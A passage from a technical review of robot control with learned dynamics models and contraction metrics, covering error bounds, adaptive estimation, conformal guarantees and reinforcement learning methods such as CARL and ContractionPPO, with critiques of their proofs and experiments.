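The most serious error in B conceals a state where the input has no effect. Manchester and Chaffey wrote their amendment because of such a state. The system

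dx/dt = −x + x²u

satisfies the weaker CCM condition with M = 1. The reference x\* = 1 with u\* = 1 is valid, but from x = 0 no input moves the state at all. The theorem that Manchester and Slotine originally stated for the weaker condition is therefore false without a further assumption. It holds if B has constant rank, equal to the number of inputs, and it also holds under C1 and C2, which all the examples in their original paper satisfy.

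A learned model can satisfy the rank assumption when the robot does not. In our own example, a network learns B = x² + 0.01 where the truth is x². The learned B is never zero, and the model predicts that a constant input of 6 takes the state from 0 past 1. The real system stays at 0, although the model error there is only 0.06. An engineer can rule this out by checking that the smallest singular value of the learned B is larger than the bound on the error in B at every state in the region, which ensures that the true matrix has full rank too. In this example both values are 0.01 at x = 0, so the test fails at the state where the input has no effect on the real system.

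## Bounding the error of a learned model and correcting it in operation

The tube calculation needs a bound ε0 on the model error along the reference and a bound L on how fast that error changes, but a learned model comes with neither. An engineer can bound the error before deployment and keep the robot where the bound is small, or estimate the error while the robot moves and cancel it. Either way, the guarantee depends on an assumption about unmeasured dynamics, and the methods differ mainly in that assumption.

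### Fitting a model that a controller can track

Singh and colleagues use a kernel method to fit the dynamics under a sampled CCM constraint. They aim for a model whose planned paths a controller can follow, but they do not bound the model's error.

As reported earlier, a simulated planar drone could track every path planned with the constrained model, but not many of those planned with ordinary regression models. All the models used the same 100 measurements and the same candidate functions, and their errors on fresh data did not predict this result. Plain least squares had by far the lowest error, at 0.072, compared with 0.342 for the constrained fit and 0.380 for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Engineers usually choose the model with the lowest error on fresh data, which in this case would have been an unsafe one. Ridge regression still produced unstable trajectories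 with 250 measurements, and least squares did even with 1,000.

The constraint needs no measurements because the inequality depends only on the model. Singh and colleagues imposed it at 2,426 states, many of which no training trajectory had visited. After training, the model still violated it at about 1% of new states.

They also flew a real quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, with training data from about two minutes of flight. With 150 measurements, the drone crashed under the ridge model's controller 14 seconds into a figure-eight manoeuvre, about 1.6 m from its reference. Under the constrained model's controller, it completed all 30 seconds but grazed the floor once. Over the period before the crash, the root-mean-square position error was 0.21 m with the constrained model and 0.43 m with ridge regression. With 1,000 measurements, ridge regression did slightly better (0.148 m against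 0.165 m).

The constraint forces the model to be stabilisable whether or not the robot is, so a stabilisable model does not prove that the robot is stabilisable. As our own example, suppose the true equation for one state is dx1/dt = 0.1x1 and no input affects it. With λ = 0.1, the rate used in these experiments, the closest fit the constraint allows is dx1/dt = −0.1x1. If the data only cover |x1| ≤ 0.1, the two differ by at most 0.02, which an engineer could mistake for sensor noise. The model has a CCM, but no controller can stop the robot from drifting away. Singh and colleagues warn that the constraint may bias the model when the system is not stabilisable.

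Chou and colleagues ran into a severe form of this problem with neural networks. When they trained the dynamics and the metric together, they usually got a valid metric for a very inaccurate model, so they fit the dynamics first and then trained the metric with the model fixed.

### An error bound that holds near the data

The method of Chou and colleagues does produce a bound on the error. It has five steps:

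1. Fit f and B to measurements of dx/dt at known states and inputs. The loss penalises the error and also how steeply it changes between training points.
2. Train a metric for the fitted model, and a controller too if B does not have a block of zeros above an invertible block.
3. Draw a ball of radius r around every training point, in the combined space of states and inputs. The union of the balls is the trusted domain.
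4. Estimate L, m_low, m_high and the feedback factor δu over the trusted domain, and check the contraction condition there.
5. Plan paths whose tubes stay inside the trusted domain and clear of obstacles.

The error bound from the previous section grows at rate L with distance from the training data. For the planar quadrotor, L = 0.007, so at a distance of 0.5 from a training point where the error is 0.002, the bound is 0.002 + 0.007 × 0.5 = 0.0055 (our arithmetic).

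Estimating L requires new measurements of the real system. The procedure draws random pairs of points from the trusted domain, calculates the slope of the error between the two points in each pair, and records the largest slope in each batch of pairs. According to extreme value theory, if the distribution of these maxima converges as the batches grow, its limit is a Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper endpoint. Chou and colleagues fit a Weibull distribution to the maxima, test the fit, and use the distribution's upper endpoint plus a confidence margin as L.

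They set the margin so that each estimated constant is valid with probability 0.975, and multiply these probabilities to get the probability that the whole guarantee holds, which is 88% for five constants. Multiplying assumes that the estimates fail independently. Without that assumption, the probability is still at least 87.5%, because the five failure probabilities add up to 12.5% (our own arithmetic). The 88% is the probability that all the estimates are valid, not the share of runs that succeed. If the estimate of L is too low, every plan uses the same wrong value.

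The 0.975 also depends on the quality of the Weibull fit, and random pairs can miss steep changes over short distances. The error 0.01 sin(100x) from earlier sections has a maximum slope of 1, but two points must be within about 0.016 of each other for the slope between them to exceed 0.9 (our own arithmetic). Random pairs are rarely that close in an eight-dimensional domain, such as that of a planar quadrotor with six states and two inputs. The fitted distribution can then match the samples well but have an upper endpoint far below the true L.

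A larger radius r gives the planner more room, but it admits points where the model is less accurate, which raises L and widens the tubes. Chou and colleagues start from the smallest r that makes the trusted domain connected. They then increase it as long as the contraction condition holds, and keep the value that leaves the most room around a worst-case tube.

### Planning inside the trusted domain

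The planner grows a tree of possible paths from the starting state. At each step it picks a point on the tree, applies a random input for a random time in the learned model, and calculates how the tube widens along the new piece. It keeps the piece only if the tube clears all obstacles and the reference stays within

r − (tube radius) − (largest feedback correction)

of some training point, measured over states and inputs together. This ensures that the real robot stays in the trusted domain even at the edge of its tube and with the largest correction.

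The published constants for the quadrotor are λ = 0.09, κ = 7.3 and δu = 1.96, which make the effective rate λ − κL(1 + δu) about −0.06. Because this rate is negative, the tube keeps widening, and the guarantee covers only manoeuvres of limited length. For a drone that starts on its reference, the bound grows to 42ε0 after 5 seconds and 100ε0 after 10. With r = 1, the tube's radius can be at most 0.34, even if the reference passes exactly through training points, so a 10-second plan is possible only if ε0 is below 0.0034 (our own arithmetic).

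Chou and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on three tasks. The first used a 4D car, the wheeled robot from the background section. They drew its training data from headings within 1 radian of straight ahead and speeds of at least 0.3, which avoids the states where this robot has no suitable metric. The second used a 6D quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The third was to drag a rope by its head so that its tail reached a target without the rope hitting an obstacle. The rope model has ten links and 22 states but only two inputs.

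Each of the four baselines used a simpler error bound, ignored the trusted domain, or did both. The table shows how many trials ended with the robot outside its calculated tube.

| Error bound used by the planner | Car (50 trials) | Quadrotor (65) | Rope (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying bound, inside the domain (Chou and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, inside the domain | 6 | 14 | 10 |
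| Largest training error, inside the domain | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any | 6 |
| Largest training error, free to leave | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Varying bound, free to leave | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The last row shows that the varying bound is useless without the trusted domain, because L was estimated only inside it. Using the largest training error as the bound everywhere also failed. That bound was so large for the quadrotor that the planner found no path, but it was too small for the rope, because the error between training points can exceed the error at any of them. When the model error pushed the rope out of the trusted domain, the learned controller applied large inputs and the system became unstable.

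The zeros in the first row are encouraging, but the rope result rests on only ten trials. Ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26% with 95% confidence, while for the quadrotor the limit is 4.5% (our arithmetic). The rope's constants also leave little margin. The contraction check covers tracking errors up to 0.105, and the tube can reach that size after about 11 seconds even if the model is exact along the reference (our arithmetic).

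Moving the method from simulation to a real robot would be difficult. Training used 50,000 measurements for the car, 245,000 for the quadrotor and 41,000 for the rope, with 5,000 to 10,000 more to estimate the constants. The error bound assumes that all of these measurements are noise-free. Estimating L also requires independent random points from the trusted domain, and a real drone would have to fly to each one, whereas a simulator can start from any state. Planning took between one and nine minutes on average, so the planner could not react to a pedestrian stepping into the path.

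### Adapting to unknown constants

Adaptive control corrects the model while the robot moves. The main method of Lopez and Slotine requires a matched error of the form

d = B(x)Φ(x)θ

where the engineer knows the functions in Φ and only the constants θ are unknown. A friction torque proportional to speed with an unknown coefficient fits this form. The error of a neural network generally does not, because nobody knows which functions make it up.

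The controller keeps an estimate θ̂ of the constants. With u_0 for the ordinary CCM control and γ′(1) for the direction in which the geodesic from the reference arrives at the robot, the law is

u = u_0 − Φ(x)θ̂
dθ̂/dt = ΓΦ(x)ᵀB(x)ᵀM(x)γ′(1)

where Γ is a diagonal matrix of adaptation rates. (Lopez and Slotine define the error with the opposite sign, so the signs in their formulas differ.) The estimate changes in whichever direction would have reduced the tracking error, and stops changing when the robot reaches its reference.

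This law guarantees asymptotic convergence, meaning that the tracking error goes to zero but at no guaranteed rate. With E the squared geodesic distance to the reference, the sum

E + (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΓ⁻¹(θ̂ − θ)

changes at a rate of at most −2λE, so it never increases. But E alone can increase as long as the second term falls at least as fast.

The two-state example from the section on computing the control shows what this means in practice. Suppose the true second equation is dx2/dt = u + 1.2x2, the coefficient 1.2 is unknown, the target is the origin, and Γ = 1. The closed loop is then

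dx2/dt = (0.2 − θ̂)x2 − ⅔x2³, dθ̂/dt = x2²

If the estimate θ̂ starts at zero, x2 grows from any small starting value until θ̂ passes 0.2. Starting from 0.001, x2 climbs to 0.18 before it decays. No finite overshoot factor κ bounds this growth for all starting errors. The estimate also never reaches the true value of 1.2. It ends at 0.37 in this run and at 0.86 if x2 starts at 1, and the final rate of convergence depends on that end value (our own calculation).

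If the engineer knows a range for each constant, a high-gain feedback term guarantees that the error falls exponentially to a fixed level, as the previous section explained. Adaptation removes the remaining error, but without a guaranteed rate.

Lopez and Slotine also cover extended matched errors, using a metric that is valid for every possible value of the unknown constants. They tested both cases in simulation on a three-state system with three unknown constants. The system converged with adaptation but went unstable without it, and they stopped that run after 2 seconds. Keeping the estimates of the constants within known ranges reduced the peak error by a third.

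The same terms can be added to a learned controller that contracts for all values of the constants. But the adaptation law uses γ′(1), so the robot would again have to compute geodesics, which neural controllers such as C3M avoid doing (our own observation).

### Estimating the error as it occurs

The controller of Zhao and colleagues does not need to know which functions make up the error. It assumes that

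dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)(u + φ(x))

with f and B known and φ unknown. A neural network learns φ from flight data, but the tracking guarantee does not depend on the network being accurate. It relies on an estimator that works out the current value of φ from the robot's motion.

The estimator runs a prediction x̂ of the state alongside the robot:

dx̂/dt = f(x) + B(x)u + σ − a(x̂ − x)

The correction σ stays constant for a sampling time T, and then takes the new value

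σ = −a(x̂ − x)/(exp(aT) − 1)

For small T this is close to −(x̂ − x)/T, the gap between prediction and measurement divided by the time it took to build up. Multiplying σ by the pseudoinverse of B gives an estimate of φ.

The controller then applies the minimum-effort law, but adds the estimate of φ to the model and requires enough extra contraction to cover the worst estimation error δ. Without input limits, some control always meets this requirement, however large δ is, so the system converges exponentially to the reference at the full rate λ even if the network has learned nothing. This guarantee is stronger than a tube, which allows a lasting error.

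The guarantee requires a metric that satisfies C1 and C2, an upper bound on |φ|, and a Lipschitz constant for φ. The planner also has to stay far enough inside the motor limits to leave room for both φ and the feedback.

The sampling time is the weak point. In their planar drone simulation, Zhao and colleagues wanted δ = 0.1, which under their formula required a sampling time T of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ seconds, or almost five million updates per second. They used 0.002 seconds instead, after finding in simulation that it was more than fast enough. This is nearly 10,000 times longer than the proof allows, so the proof does not cover the controller they tested.

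A faster computer would not close this gap, because the estimator magnifies sensor noise by a factor of about 1/T. At T = 0.002, an error of 0.001 in the measured state shifts σ by 0.5. At the T the proof requires, an error of 0.000001 would shift it by 4.9 (our arithmetic).

Exact convergence also requires a discontinuous control. Take the one-state system dx/dt = u + φ with its target at zero. To overcome an estimation error of up to δ, the control must push down by at least δ when x is slightly positive and up by at least δ when x is slightly negative, so it jumps by 2δ or more at the target (our own derivation). Zhao and colleagues treat the control as continuous in their proof. On a digital controller, the jump makes the motors switch back and forth near the reference.

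In simulation, the drone started 2 m from each reference, converged to it, then followed it closely, whether the learned model was good, moderate or absent. With a standard CCM controller that ignored the model error, the drone strayed far off course and sometimes hit an obstacle, except when the learned model was good. The adaptive controller of Lopez and Slotine tracked poorly with the moderate model, possibly because the second-degree polynomials that Zhao and colleagues used as the functions in Φ could not represent the network's remaining error.

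A good learned model still improved performance. It let the planner route the drone around areas with strong disturbances. This lowered the cost on all three tasks, while poorer models sometimes raised it. A good model also made the controller more tolerant of input delays of 10 and 30 milliseconds. The estimator then only has to supply a small correction, and a low-pass filter can remove the rapid oscillations that a delay causes.

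### Incremental stability with an unknown drift

The methods of Chou, Zhao and their colleagues bound the distance between the robot and its reference. As the previous section showed, such a bound does not imply that two trajectories of the real robot converge to each other. In their November 2026 paper, Sangeerth and colleagues prove incremental stability for the real system by bounding the derivative of the model's error as well as its size.

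Gaussian process regression estimates the unknown drift f from measurements and gives an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. With high probability, the error at every state is at most a known multiple of this uncertainty. Each partial derivative of the error is bounded by the same multiple of the uncertainty in that derivative. These derivative bounds give a Lipschitz constant for the error without sampling pairs of points.

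The controller uses the coordinates z = (x − x_c)/h(x), described in an earlier section, which go to infinity at the edge of the safe set. It cancels the learned drift, pulls z towards zero with a gain k, and adds an external command v. It also includes a damping term against model error, whose effect on z grows near the edge. If two robots receive the same command, the distance between them in z shrinks at a rate of at least k − L_D, where L_D combines the effects of the model error, its derivative and the damping term. A 2025 design by some of the same researchers bounded the errors at the two robots separately, which left a constant offset. The new design bounds the difference between the two errors, and this bound goes to zero as the robots approach each other.

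The first example is a Van der Pol oscillator with a five-lobed safe set and 1,500 noisy measurements of the drift. With k = 2, the guaranteed rate is 0.55, so L_D uses up almost three quarters of the gain (our arithmetic). The second is a Lotka–Volterra system, a predator–prey model, with k = 1.5 and a rate of 1.10. In both cases the certificate holds with probability at least 0.998. The complete design for the oscillator took 19 seconds. A neural controller built by a competing method took 21 minutes to train, and its stability conditions failed on about a third of the test samples.

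The probability of 0.998 depends on knowing an upper bound on a norm that measures how large and irregular the true drift is. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated this bound from the simulation model, which an engineer with an unknown robot does not have. The method also requires that B is known exactly and, as noted earlier, that the inputs can push the state in every direction.

A 2025 method by Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei assumes instead that the dynamics are polynomial. According to Sangeerth and colleagues, it constructs an incrementally stabilising controller from trajectory data and leaves no lasting offset, but does not provide a safe set. The polynomial assumption lets a finite data set determine the dynamics everywhere. For example, a polynomial of degree 3 in two states has ten coefficients, so ten well-placed exact measurements determine it (our own illustration). If the true equations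 contain a sine or a friction term that changes abruptly, the fitted polynomial can be badly wrong outside the measured range, and the certificate then applies to the fitted model rather than the real system.

### What each method needs to know in advance

A finite data set cannot by itself bound a model's error, because the true dynamics could spike between two measurements. Each method that gives a guarantee makes an assumption that rules out such spikes.

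| Method | What the engineer must know or assume | Errors covered | Guarantee for the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | The robot is stabilisable; B has a block of zeros above an invertible block | No bound on the error | None |
| Chou and colleagues | Random samples reveal L; measurements are free of noise | Any, including errors that depend on the input | A tube inside the trusted domain, with about 88% confidence |
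| Lopez and Slotine | f, B and the functions in Φ | Matched or extended matched, with unknown constants | Convergence without a guaranteed rate |
| Zhao and colleagues | f, B, and bounds on the size and slope of φ | Matched, depending on the state | Exponential convergence, if sampling is fast enough |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | B, with at least as many independent inputs as states; a norm bound on the drift | Any error in the drift | Incremental stability inside a safe set, with 99.8% confidence in their examples |
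| Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei | The dynamics are polynomial | Unknown polynomial dynamics | Incremental stability |

Most of these methods cannot handle errors that are to be expected on ordinary robots. Tyre slip on the wheeled robot is unmatched, so neither the controller of Zhao and colleagues nor the matched version of Lopez and Slotine's controller can cancel it. When a drone picks up a parcel of unknown mass, the acceleration produced by each unit of thrust changes. The error then depends on the input, so Φ and φ cannot represent it, because they depend only on the state. Of the methods with a guarantee for robots that have fewer inputs than states, only that of Chou and colleagues covers both cases without further changes. But it needs data recorded with slipping tyres or with that parcel on board, because a different load changes the dynamics and invalidates the old estimate of L.

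## Reinforcement learning with a contraction metric

Most methods in the previous section start from a control law that someone derived from a metric, and then correct it for model error. Reinforcement learning finds the control law by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each time step the policy, a neural network, receives the state and chooses an input. The simulator moves the robot, and a formula assigns the result a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to increase the return,

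r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state, so that the algorithm can tell which inputs did better than expected.

The algorithm needs only the simulator's output, not f, B or their derivatives. It also keeps reducing the error over whole runs, whereas C3M stops improving the controller once its inequalities hold. But a high average return does not bound the error from any particular starting state. Researchers have tried to obtain that bound by including a contraction metric in the reward, the training loss, or a filter applied to the policy's output. *Stable modular control via contraction theory for reinforcement learning* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2024) instead restricts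 the network itself. It splits the controller into modules, which turns stability into linear constraints on the gradients of the control networks. Some of these constraints can be met just by switching the signs of weights.

### CARL: a metric in the reward

Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction Actor-Critic*, use the metric to define the reward. They later renamed the method CARL, for contraction-aware reinforcement learning. *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* accepted the revised paper in August 2026, according to a notice from the researchers' laboratory, LIRA's *Our paper on contraction-aware RL was accepted to T-RO!* (2026). Training has four steps:

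1. Fit neural networks for f and B to measurements of dx/dt at known states and inputs.
2. Train a metric generator, a network that outputs M for each state, using C3M's loss and the fitted model.
3. Freeze the generator and update the policy several times in a simulator with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.
4. Update the generator for the new policy and repeat.

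With δx = x − x\*, the reward is

1/(1 + δxᵀMδx)

plus a small bonus for varied actions. It equals 1 on the reference and falls towards 0 far from it.

An earlier linear example shows what the metric contributes. For dx1/dt = x1 + x2, dx2/dt = u, x1 can return from 1 to 0 only if x2 first becomes negative. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, −2) is therefore progress, but with M = I the reward falls from 0.5 to 0.17. With the valid metric M = (5, 2; 2, 1), it rises from 0.17 to 0.5 (our own arithmetic). A policy trained with M = I can still learn this manoeuvre, but only by discovering that accepting a lower reward now leads to a higher reward later.

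The generator outputs a probability distribution and draws M from it, which is meant to stop training from settling too early on a poor metric. When Cho and colleagues replaced this generator with one that outputs a single metric, the errors changed by less than their confidence intervals on all four test systems.

### Training on narrow data

The data-coverage experiment compares two ways of collecting the measurements for step 1. The broad data set has 100,000 states and inputs drawn uniformly from the allowed ranges. The narrow one has 10,000 samples recorded along reference trajectories with noise added to the controls, which is closer to what a real robot can provide. The table gives the mean tracking error and 95% confidence interval over five training runs. PPO here uses M = I and needs no fitted model.

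| System | C3M, broad | C3M, narrow | CARL, broad | CARL, narrow | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 10.8 ± 1.8 | 1.07 ± 0.05 | 1.47 ± 0.11 | 1.56 ± 0.18 |
| Planar drone | 29.6 ± 6.4 | 33.2 ± 12.9 | 7.49 ± 0.84 | 7.87 ± 1.14 | 12.7 ± 3.8 |
| Neural lander | 2.63 ± 0.44 | 3.88 ± 1.13 | 2.47 ± 0.42 | 2.53 ± 0.83 | 2.64 ± 0.48 |
| Quadrotor | 6.97 ± 1.72 | 5.96 ± 1.63 | 5.55 ± 1.36 | 5.75 ± 1.54 | 5.84 ± 1.13 |

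The error is again the area under the normalised tracking error curve, now with a penalty for runs that end early. (The printed formula leaves out the time step. Without it, the starting error alone would contribute 1 to the sum, and the car would have to reach its reference almost exactly after one step.)

On the car, narrow data raised C3M's error tenfold and CARL's by 37%. CARL also clearly beat C3M on the planar drone with either data set. The two methods' intervals overlap on the neural lander and the quadrotor with both data sets, and on the car with broad data.

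CARL's advantage over plain PPO is less certain. With broad data, their intervals don't overlap on the car and the planar drone. With narrow data, they overlap on all four systems, though only slightly on the planar drone. A metric trained on a poor model may therefore add little to the reward.

The comparison with C3M also favours CARL in two ways. First, CARL's policy trains in a simulator that runs the true equations, so narrow data can degrade only its metric. C3M learns both its metric and its controller from the fitted model, although an engineer who has the true equations could give them to C3M as well. Second, CARL's policy receives several upcoming reference states, while C3M's controller receives only the current one.

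The other baselines' results changed considerably between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, a linear-quadratic regulator had the lowest error on the car, 1.5 against 1.7 for the new method. In the final version, the regulator's error is 9.6 and the new method's is 1.07. The definition of the error also changed, but that alone would not reverse the order, so the result probably depends on how the researchers set up the regulator and its model.

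### Three real robots

Cho and colleagues tested CARL, C3M and PPO on a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged walker. For each robot, they recorded 26 trajectories and used 20 to fit a model, five to choose the best policy and one as the test path. Each method then tracked that path from five starting positions. They trained the policies in a simulator built from the fitted model. Randomising a simulator's parameters is a common way to prepare a policy for errors in the simulator, but they did not do this.

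The wheeled TurtleBot3 ran for 20 seconds with ten control updates per second. CARL tracked the path most closely, PPO jittered, and C3M did not follow the path at all. The choice of inputs is the likely cause of C3M's failure. A poor second model was not the cause, because C3M had direct access to the fitted equations here. These equations treat speed as an input, which makes the drift f zero, and an earlier section showed that condition C1 then fails for every metric. The loss for CARL's metric generator includes the same unattainable term, but CARL's policy can still improve by trial and error.

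The flapping-wing drone was too unstable for direct control, so the researchers used the model to convert the policy's commands into a target position, and the drone's built-in position controller steered it there. All three methods had large errors. C3M and PPO soon steered the drone out of the safety zone, which ended the flight, while CARL completed more of the path with a smaller error. Because the built-in controller helped stabilise the drone, these flights do not test the closed loop that the theory describes.

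The Jethexa walker has 18 joints and 23 state variables, far more than the quadrotor in the certification work. Its inputs are joint speeds, so the drift is again zero and C1 cannot hold. CARL had the lowest error in simulation and on the robot, and several C3M runs diverged. Training CARL took 8% longer than training C3M and 18% longer than training PPO.

These tests show that CARL can work on hardware where C3M fails, but they give little evidence about reliability. The confidence intervals are based on five starts on one path with one trained policy per method, so they do not include variation between training runs. By our own calculation, even five successes in five independent runs would only rule out failure rates above 45% with 95% confidence.

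### What the convergence theorems require

Let C = δxᵀMδx. Cho and colleagues assume that some policy shrinks C by a factor of at least exp(2λΔt) in every time step Δt, and that training finds the policy with the highest possible return. They prove that this optimal policy's tracking error then goes to zero for any discount factor γ below 1. They define the cost of a step as c = 1 − reward = C/(1 + C). The contracting policy's total cost is small whenever the error is small, and the optimal policy's total cost is no higher, so the optimal policy cannot leave a lasting error.

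The 2025 version of the proof should not be used. It showed only that the discounted sum of costs is finite, which is true of every policy because no cost exceeds 1.

For exponential convergence, the final version requires

γ < exp(2λ̃Δt) − 1

where λ̃ describes how fast c shrinks under the contracting policy. It is lower than λ because c levels off when the error is large. With λ = 0.5, the value used in training, the limit on γ is at most 0.105 at 10 updates per second and 0.051 at 20. If C starts at 1, λ̃ is 0.26 and the limit at 10 updates per second falls to 0.053. Training used γ = 0.99. Cho and colleagues do not state their simulator's time step, but it would have to exceed 0.69 seconds for 0.99 to qualify, which is far too long for a drone. With γ = 0.1, a reward two steps ahead counts for 1%, so a policy that met the condition would lose the long-term view that reinforcement learning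 is supposed to provide (our own arithmetic).

The condition turns out to be unnecessary if the definition of exponential stability allows an overshoot, as the one used here does. Let J be the optimal policy's total discounted cost from the current state, and let q = exp(−2λ̃Δt). The contracting policy's total is at most c/(1 − γq), so J is too. The total from the next state is (J − c)/γ, and substituting c ≥ (1 − γq)J shows that it is at most qJ. So J shrinks by the factor q at every step, and because c never exceeds J,

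c_k ≤ qᵏ c_0/(1 − γq)

after k steps. This holds for every γ below 1. At 10 updates per second with γ = 0.99 and C never above 1, it allows c to overshoot by a factor of 17 (our derivation from the paper's lemmas).

The need for an exact optimum is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the trained policy's total cost is within η of the optimum at every state. With the same numbers, the argument then shows only that c eventually falls to about 1.2η or less. Since c is always below 1, this bound is trivial once η exceeds 0.83. Total costs can be as high as 100 when γ = 0.99, so even a policy within 1% of that range (η = 1) has no guarantee (our own derivation). PPO does not provide any bound on η.

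The assumption about the contracting policy is also stronger than it looks. The reward measures the straight-line gap using M at one state, while the contraction inequality ensures that the geodesic distance shrinks. These two measures agree when M is constant, but when M varies, a policy can satisfy the inequality while C temporarily rises.

### Conformal bounds on model error

CARL's third theorem allows for a difference between the model and the robot. It builds on conformal prediction, which an earlier section used to bound the tracking error of the next test run. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) apply the same method to the model error in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*. They score each calibration run by its largest error |d| and calculate a bound Q that the next run's largest error exceeds with probability at most δ.

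Q can then replace ε in the tube calculation. The engineer does not need a Lipschitz constant, a matched error or a list of possible error functions.

The stated probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Hsu and Tsukamoto give the distribution of the true probability for one fixed set. With 540 runs and δ = 5%, the true probability is usually between 93% and 97%. With 19 runs, the minimum for δ = 5%, it is below 85.4% for one set in twenty (our own arithmetic). An engineer who can collect only the minimum should not quote 95% for the controller that goes into service.

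*Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2025) combines this bound with a control contraction metric. A network predicts the model error, and the controller subtracts the part that the inputs can cancel before applying the minimum-effort law. Q therefore has to cover only the prediction errors and the part of the model error that the inputs cannot cancel. In a simulated three-state system whose actuators were in part only half as effective as the model assumed, 96.7% of 245 test runs stayed inside the tube, against a target of 95%. Without the prediction, most runs left the tube. All ten runs of a simulated planar aircraft stayed inside.

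All of this requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that reordering the runs would not change the scores' joint probability distribution. A different floor, a heavier load, a new planner or the use of Q itself can break this assumption. Wei and colleagues point out that a planner which keeps clear of obstacles by the width of the tube produces different paths from those in the calibration runs. They suggest using one part of the calibration data to set the planner's clearance and another to recalculate the error bound. We deduce that if the second bound is larger than the first, the clearance is too small and the engineer has to plan again. Hsu and Tsukamoto's controllers have a similar problem because Q is part of the control law, so the runs that use Q may differ from the runs that produced it.

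Reinforcement learning makes this worse because every policy update changes the states the robot visits. Hsu and Tsukamoto mention a weighted form of conformal prediction that still holds under such shifts, but with a lower guaranteed probability. If all weights are equal and swapping the new score with any calibration score changes the joint distribution by a total variation distance of 0.1, a 95% guarantee becomes about 85% (our arithmetic). *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates how far one update can shift the distribution and extends the guarantee to the next policy. It does this for Lyapunov and barrier functions, not for contraction metrics.

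CARL's own theorem, as printed, gives no useful bound even when the runs are exchangeable. It concerns the quantity

(1/N) √(C_0 + C_1 + … + C_{N−1})

as the number of time steps N grows. If C never exceeds 100, this is at most 10/√N, which goes to zero however badly the robot tracks. Dividing by √N instead would give the root-mean-square error. The paper's argument then supports a limit of √m_high Q/λ, provided that the optimal policy's total error is no larger than the contracting policy's (our own derivation). The proof assumes this too. It does not follow from the training objective, which discounts later errors and gives less weight to large ones.

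### ContractionPPO: a metric in the training loss

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 to hold a handstand on a moving platform. The policy reads the joint sensors and outputs target joint angles, and a conventional controller drives the joints towards them 200 times a second. A metric network, trained alongside the policy, also receives the exact position and velocity of the robot's body from the simulator. The robot does not need this network after training.

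With e for the difference between the actual and desired states and V = eᵀMe, the training loss adds this term to PPO's own:

0.01 · max(0, (dV/dt + αV)/V + ε)

The contraction term is zero when V shrinks at rate α or faster with a margin of ε, where α is twice the contraction rate λ. Further terms penalise eigenvalues of M outside a chosen range. In an implementation, the contraction term should also adjust the policy's weights. The printed formula lists it as depending only on the metric's weights, in which case it could not influence the policy.

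The results table reports failure rates over 2,500 simulated episodes of 0% for ContractionPPO, 20% for RMA (which adapts to conditions it infers from recent motion) and 99% for plain PPO, but the text of the paper gives 10%, 38% and 89%. Both sets of figures rank the methods in the same order, but the discrepancy leaves the actual rates uncertain. With M fixed at the identity, every episode failed, which suggests that learning the metric was essential. Zinage and colleagues also tested the real robot in winds of up to 9.6 m/s, and it kept its handstand within a circle of radius 0.8 m, although the policy had never trained with wind.

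They call the controller certified, but the theorem behind that claim has a sign error. The contraction inequality contains +αM, so a faster rate α should be harder to certify. In the theorem, α appears with a minus sign, which makes a faster rate easier to certify. Take dx/dt = x with M = 1, where trajectories move apart exponentially. The printed test reduces to 2 < α, so it certifies this system for α = 3. With the correct sign, the test requires α plus a sum of matrix norms to be negative, which is impossible because none of these terms can be negative (our own check). Taking norms discards information the proof requires about whether the closed loop shrinks or grows the gap between trajectories.

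The disturbance bound also needs correcting because it uses α as the rate at which distances shrink. The inequality gives a rate of α/2, so the correct tube radius is twice the printed one. The theory also assumes smooth dynamics, but a robot balancing on its legs makes and breaks contact with the platform, so its dynamics are not smooth.

The loss is therefore the only evidence of contraction, and a low loss is evidence only for the states visited in training. The handstand results are impressive as test results, but a certificate would require verifying the contraction inequality over a region of the state space, and this robot has many more state variables than the ten-state quadrotor.

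### A contraction filter for training on hardware

CARL and ContractionPPO both train in a simulator. *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data* (2022) instead learns a policy and metric from recorded trajectories, and reports faster convergence on simulated goal-reaching tasks when training enforces contraction. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026), Maitan, Toschi and colleagues trained on the real machine, where a bad exploratory action can cause damage.

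Their test bench is a hydraulic cylinder that pushes against a stiff spring, and the task is to make the force follow a reference. A conventional controller computes the valve current, and the policy adjusts its two gains 100 times a second. Before the current reaches the valve, a filter adds the smallest correction Δu that satisfies

2vᵀMBΔu ≤ −vᵀ(Ṁ + (A + BK)ᵀM + M(A + BK) + 2λM)v

with λ = 0.1. A network supplies M. Maitan and colleagues trained it on simulated runs that they had labelled stable or unstable, with a loss that favours negative values of the contraction expression on stable runs and positive values on unstable ones.

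The vector v has eight entries, one per state variable, but the filter sets all except the force error to zero. It therefore checks contraction in only one direction and can miss growth in others. In our own example, the quadratic form of the matrix (−1, 2; 2, −1) is −1 for the vector (1, 0), but the matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 in the direction (1, 1).

Maitan and colleagues tested the filter by giving the controller random gains that made the machine unstable. With the filter on, the machine stayed stable, and the average correction was only 0.3% of the maximum output. The share of time steps that violated the filter's condition fell from 74.75% to 37.5%. (The paper describes these as steps where the condition was "verified", but the known stable controller scores 0.14%, so the figures must count violations.) The filter could not prevent instability when the proportional gain was above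 100. The researchers suspect that sensor noise or the filter's limited update rate was the cause.

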